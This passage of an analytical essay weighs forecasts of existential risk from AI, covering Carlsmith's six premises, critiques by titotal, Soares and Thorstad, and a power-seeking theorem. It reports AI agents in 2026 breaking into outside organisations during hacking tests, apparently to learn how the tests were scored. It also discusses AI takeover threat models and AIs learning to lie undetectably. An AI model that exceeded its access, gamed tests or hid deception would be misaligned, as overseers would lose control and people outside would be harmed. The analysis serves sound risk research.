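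The pseudonymous physicist titotal objected to the accelerating curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If *T* is the first doubling time and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, the time needed for *n* doublings is

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As *n* grows, this approaches *T*/*a*, which is 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether AI starts with tasks of fifteen minutes or a billionth of a second. Somebody who changed the starting value in the full simulation to 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035 for superhuman coders.

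titotal also found that the 10% was a single fixed number with no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential in the model. Hobbhahn had made the same complaint about Cotra's rates. Lifland checked the critique for errors, agreed with parts of it and removed one of his arguments for the curve. An updated version of the model gave the 10% a range.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the criticism but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique but still defended using such models. The forecasters called their model the "least bad" one available, while titotal worried mainly that people were basing life decisions on it. Yudkowsky had given a similar reason for throwing Cotra's model away.

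The objection to the curve is sound, because the data have little effect on a forecast that hardly depends on what AI can do today. But it applies only to the simulations that use the accelerating curve. In the constant-doubling version, the starting point does affect the forecast. If AI had to go from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes first, that would add about 36 doublings, or more than thirteen years at 4.5 months each.

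## Events since 2021 against the six premises

By late 2026, the first two of Carlsmith's six premises had largely come true, more than forty years before his deadline. Companies build and sell AI agents and have strong reasons to do so. Those agents have caused far less than $1 trillion in damage. There is more evidence than in 2021 about whether safe systems are much harder to build, but it is ambiguous.

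| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | AI agents plan and carry out long tasks, and some have broken into outside computers | Nearly settled |
| Strong incentives | Leading AI companies compete to sell agents | Settled |
| Safety much harder | Developers have struggled to keep agents within their limits | Suggestive |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | Several break-ins, far below the threshold | Has not happened |
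| Nearly all humans lose power | None | Open |
| Existential catastrophe | None | Open |

### Planning agents and the demand for them

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions for dangerous planning. He distinguished an AI that can make plans from one whose plans control its behaviour, since a language model might make plans without following them. The agents now on sale seem to do both, at least for tasks such as programming. The main remaining doubt is whether they outperform the best humans at any task that brings real power. Hacking is a strong candidate, but an AI could break into a company without being better than the best human hackers.

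Soares set a higher bar in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he wrote that he worried about systems that could think long and deeply enough to do something like design working nanomachines. No AI is known to have done this, so by his definition even the first stage hasn't happened yet.

The premise about incentives is easier to settle. Carlsmith pointed out in 2025 that AI companies are trying to make assistants and employees that are better than human ones, and that an AI needs to plan and care about results to run a company or finish a week-long programming project. He was less sure that companies need AIs with long-term goals. An AI with ten minutes to finish a task may not have time to use any computers it steals. But helping a company grow over five years, or managing someone's retirement savings, requires caring about the more distant future.

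### The break-ins of 2026

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives a baseline for the premise about safety. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them. For example, a healthcare system trained to predict costs rated Black patients as less sick than White patients even when the Black patients had more chronic illnesses, because less money had been spent on their care. But she found no public example of misaligned power-seeking. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", although the six researchers she interviewed all worked on this risk and none was a sceptic.

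Three years later, there were several possible examples. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

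These incidents resemble what Carlsmith described in 2021. The agents gained access that nobody meant them to have, and in the Hugging Face case they apparently did so as a means to another goal. But their developers had given them hacking tasks, and going beyond the limits of a hacking test falls far short of trying to keep power over people.

The incidents show that current methods don't reliably keep agents within their limits, but Carlsmith's premise compares the difficulty of building safe and unsafe systems. A September 2026 Reuters report is more relevant to that comparison. It said OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could evidently build a commercially attractive model before it could make that model safe enough. This supports the premise, but a few months' delay would not show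 that safety is *much* harder.

No AI has yet caused $1 trillion of damage, but this is only weak evidence against the premise, which covers every year to 2070. Later systems will be more capable, and people will probably use them more widely.

### Why Carlsmith doubled his estimate

In May 2022, before any of the events above and before ChatGPT existed, Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. A year later, in an essay on how people should expect their worries about AI to change, he explained that he had decided the original number was too low fairly soon after publishing it.

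He had noticed what his 5% implied about a world in which APS systems exist. With a 65% chance of such systems by 2070, the chance of avoiding catastrophe once they exist would be

1 − 0.051 / 0.65 ≈ 92%.

When Carlsmith imagined facing machines that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to feel "More than 8% scared". If he kept the 65%, his overall estimate of more than 10% implies a risk above 15% in such a world. He doesn't say in his note which premises he changed.

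This is good evidence for part of the multiple-stage objection. Carlsmith had tried to give conditional probabilities, and he later decided that he hadn't fully imagined the conditions. He thought the mistake was a common one, and illustrated it with a person who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". From a distance, this person puts the risk of doom at 20% if the model is scary and 10% if it isn't:

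0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 18%

But if the person would put the risk at 50% on actually meeting such a model, the estimate today should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

Carlsmith had noticed something similar in himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used the models of early 2023. Yudkowsky had suspected something like this when he wrote about Silver's forecast. Still, the correction Carlsmith described only roughly doubled his estimate, and reaching Soares's 77% would take a fifteenfold increase.

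Carlsmith's latest public estimate, from when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025, is vaguer. He wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He gave no deadline, so readers can't tell whether his estimate for 2070 has risen since 2022. But he did say he had become more pessimistic after spending much of a year working out the best plan he could for making superintelligence safe.

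Carlsmith summarised the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. Luck would mean that people can control superintelligent agents without first making large scientific advances. Otherwise, developers would have to rely on less capable AIs to make those advances quickly, under commercial and geopolitical pressure. The AIs' work would be increasingly hard to check, and the AIs might be trying to undermine it. He thought no company had an adequate plan. These are mostly reasons to raise his 40% estimate for the premise that safety is difficult, though the pressure to hurry also affects whether people use unsafe systems.

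### Do later estimates rise when early stages come true?

Someone who kept all of Carlsmith's original credences would be more worried today. If the first two premises are now certain, the product of the other four is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%,

almost twice the original 5.1%. This increase doesn't support the multiple-stage objection, because none of the later credences has changed. Carlsmith's 2023 essay compares it to travelling down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8% at first and 10% once you know the waterfall is there, although you have learned nothing about its size.

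The objection's stronger prediction is that people will also raise their credences for the *later* premises once the early ones come true. Properly conditional credences should change only when people learn something further, such as how the developers behave. A large rise without such news would suggest that people had failed to imagine the earlier stages.

The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises forecast in two rounds, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. Their medians rose for the first three premises but fell for $1 trillion of damage and for humanity losing its power, the opposite of what the objection implies. This is only a weak test of the objection, because the second round included more people and open discussion, and because the early premises had become more likely but hadn't yet come true. Asking the same people again now would be more informative.

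If their credences later rise, it will still be unclear whether the new numbers are better. Carlsmith gave the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. That person shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He generally trusted his future self more about AI because he would have more evidence by then, but he called this a judgment call.

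Carlsmith also pointed out a limit on how much people should expect to change their minds. No one should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their credence will one day be *x* times higher. Otherwise the average of their possible future credences would be higher than their present one, and they should already have raised it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%. The same limit applies to how much hope people who are nearly certain of doom should expect to gain. If many confident sceptics become seriously worried over the next few years, their earlier numbers were probably too low, though a few such cases would prove little.

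### When seeking power would be worth it

In his 2025 essay on when AIs would seek power, Carlsmith wrote that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some earlier work. He argued that an AI needs more than *some* reason to seek power. It must also be able to plan and must care about results over a long enough period, and seeking power must be better overall than its other options.

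His example is an employee who considers stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of success, and if she succeeds she will have to move abroad under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid getting caught, and how satisfied she is with her job. One simple way to write this is that stealing makes sense to her if

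p × (value of the money − cost of getting it) + (1 − p) × value of failing > value of staying honest,

where *p* is the chance of success. Suppose the money is worth 10 to her, breaking her moral rules costs her 2, failing is worth −5 and staying honest is worth 3. (These values are invented.) With an even chance, stealing is worth

0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (−5) = 1.5,

so she keeps her job. If *p* rises to 90%, stealing is worth 6.7 and she steals.

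Developers can therefore reduce the risk by changing an AI's motivations or its options. Carlsmith compared this to how societies try to prevent crime, both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thought people who work on AI safety often concentrate on the extremes, such as an AI that nobody needs to guard against or safeguards that would work against any AI.

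These safeguards matter less if a superintelligent AI can take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure and can choose a method that its scruples allow, so even a slight preference for power might be enough to make it try. Carlsmith thought this situation worryingly plausible, especially if AI improves very quickly, but thought people might well be able to avoid it. Overall, he found the argument that AIs will have sufficient reason to seek power "much less clear" than the argument that they will be able to plan and have long-term goals.

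The revision gives some reason to lower the probability that weaker systems will do enormous damage, because they have more to lose from a failed attempt. It also links that damage more closely to the complete loss of human power, since a system capable of taking full control has the most reason to try. Soares had complained that the later of Carlsmith's six premises were too loosely connected, and this is a specific reason to connect two of them.

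### Thorstad's case that the premises are too high

David Thorstad, a philosopher who put the risk at 0.00002% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks the argument from instrumental convergence fails much earlier. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power may help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent may actually pursue power for that reason, and that it may pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad wrote that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He added that very few people want to rule the world.

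Thorstad accepted that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some extent, but argued that this could mean only that they value green tea slightly too much. To threaten humanity, he argued, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. Many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple programs, such as one that collected keys when it should have opened chests. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

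This answer is weak evidence about what an AI would do. Carlsmith warned in his 2021 report that more capable systems would be better at working out what people want to see, whether or not they were safe. The models of 2026 could surely explain why hacking a stranger's computers is wrong, and some of them did so anyway. But nothing they did comes close to the catastrophic pursuit of power that Thorstad says the argument requires.

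He also criticised attempts to prove mathematically that AIs will seek power, especially a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values future rewards, V(s) is the most it can earn starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The theorem shows that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of rearranging the rewards. A related result says that keeping options open tends to be the best policy.

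For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with nine states and stay in whichever it likes. If ten different rewards are shuffled among the ten states, shutting down gets the highest reward only one time in ten. In the other nine cases the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad raised three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would help an AI that already wants to disempower people, but the theorem doesn't show that an AI will want to. Second, the problem seems too easy to fix. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. With 90 such states in the example, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland 91% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to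 go there. Third, if a sophisticated agent would instead notice that these states are nearly the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

His third objection is the strongest. Shuffling an agent's rewards shows what it would do with different values, but not how likely it was to end up with them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives another possible set of values, but his upbringing was not equally likely to produce it. Training an AI isn't like shuffling rewards either, so the theorem doesn't show how often training will produce a dangerous agent.

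Carlsmith's 2025 essay predates this criticism but answers part of it. The employee who considers stealing has the same kinds of reasons for restraint as Thorstad at the bank. Carlsmith agrees that such reasons matter, but expects them to matter much less for an AI that is almost certain to succeed. His 2021 premise about damage also requires only that *some* of the systems in use seek power on a large scale, while Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of intelligent agents would do so.

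Thorstad has shown that the theorem gives little support for a high probability of catastrophe. This doesn't justify a probability as low as one in five million, because a claim can be true even if the best-known arguments for it fail. According to Carlsmith's 2023 essay, Thorstad later called even that number "too generous", but also doubted that estimating the risk was methodologically sound.

### Warning shots

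Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how people would respond to a serious AI failure that they survived. Soares predicted that they would "squander it completely". He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, and was ready to bet that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this research had doubtful benefits and only a few academics defending it, whereas large companies backed AI. He also thought people would find it easy to say that a system had caused harm only because it was too stupid.

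Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet. He could readily see this leading to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. According to Bensinger's summary, Soares replied that such a disaster might change people's minds, but that he didn't expect one, because the AI would need to be capable enough to do that much damage without being capable enough to kill everyone.

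The 2026 break-ins were tiny compared with either man's example, but they count as warning shots in the sense used in Carlsmith's 2021 report. The report also applied the term to much smaller events, including AI agents breaking out of contained environments or getting unauthorised access to resources.

AI companies did respond. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. In September, after further incidents, it shelved the October release and said it would pause training and other tool-using work with its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The American government did less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never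 to "stifle" AI.

Soares can point out that the pauses were temporary and voluntary, and that the President refused to slow development. He had predicted that business interests would overpower any resistance. Carlsmith can reply that companies gave up valuable training time and a product launch over incidents with no reported deaths. Soares had written that a warning shot probably wouldn't "even make a dent" in the momentum behind AI research, and these pauses were at least a small dent. Carlsmith had also expected long delays between developing a system and using it widely, and the shelved release is one example.

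So far, the companies have behaved somewhat more as Carlsmith expected, and the government more as Soares expected. Neither is strong evidence about what would happen after a disaster, because a small response to a small incident is compatible with either a drastic response or no lasting change after a large one.

The two men disagreed less about this than their examples suggest. In his report, Carlsmith called it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, partly because a developer may correct an AI's behaviour without correcting its objectives. If developers penalise an AI for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only lies that they won't detect. The same could happen with break-ins, so if reports of them stop, the agents may have become either safer or better at avoiding detection.
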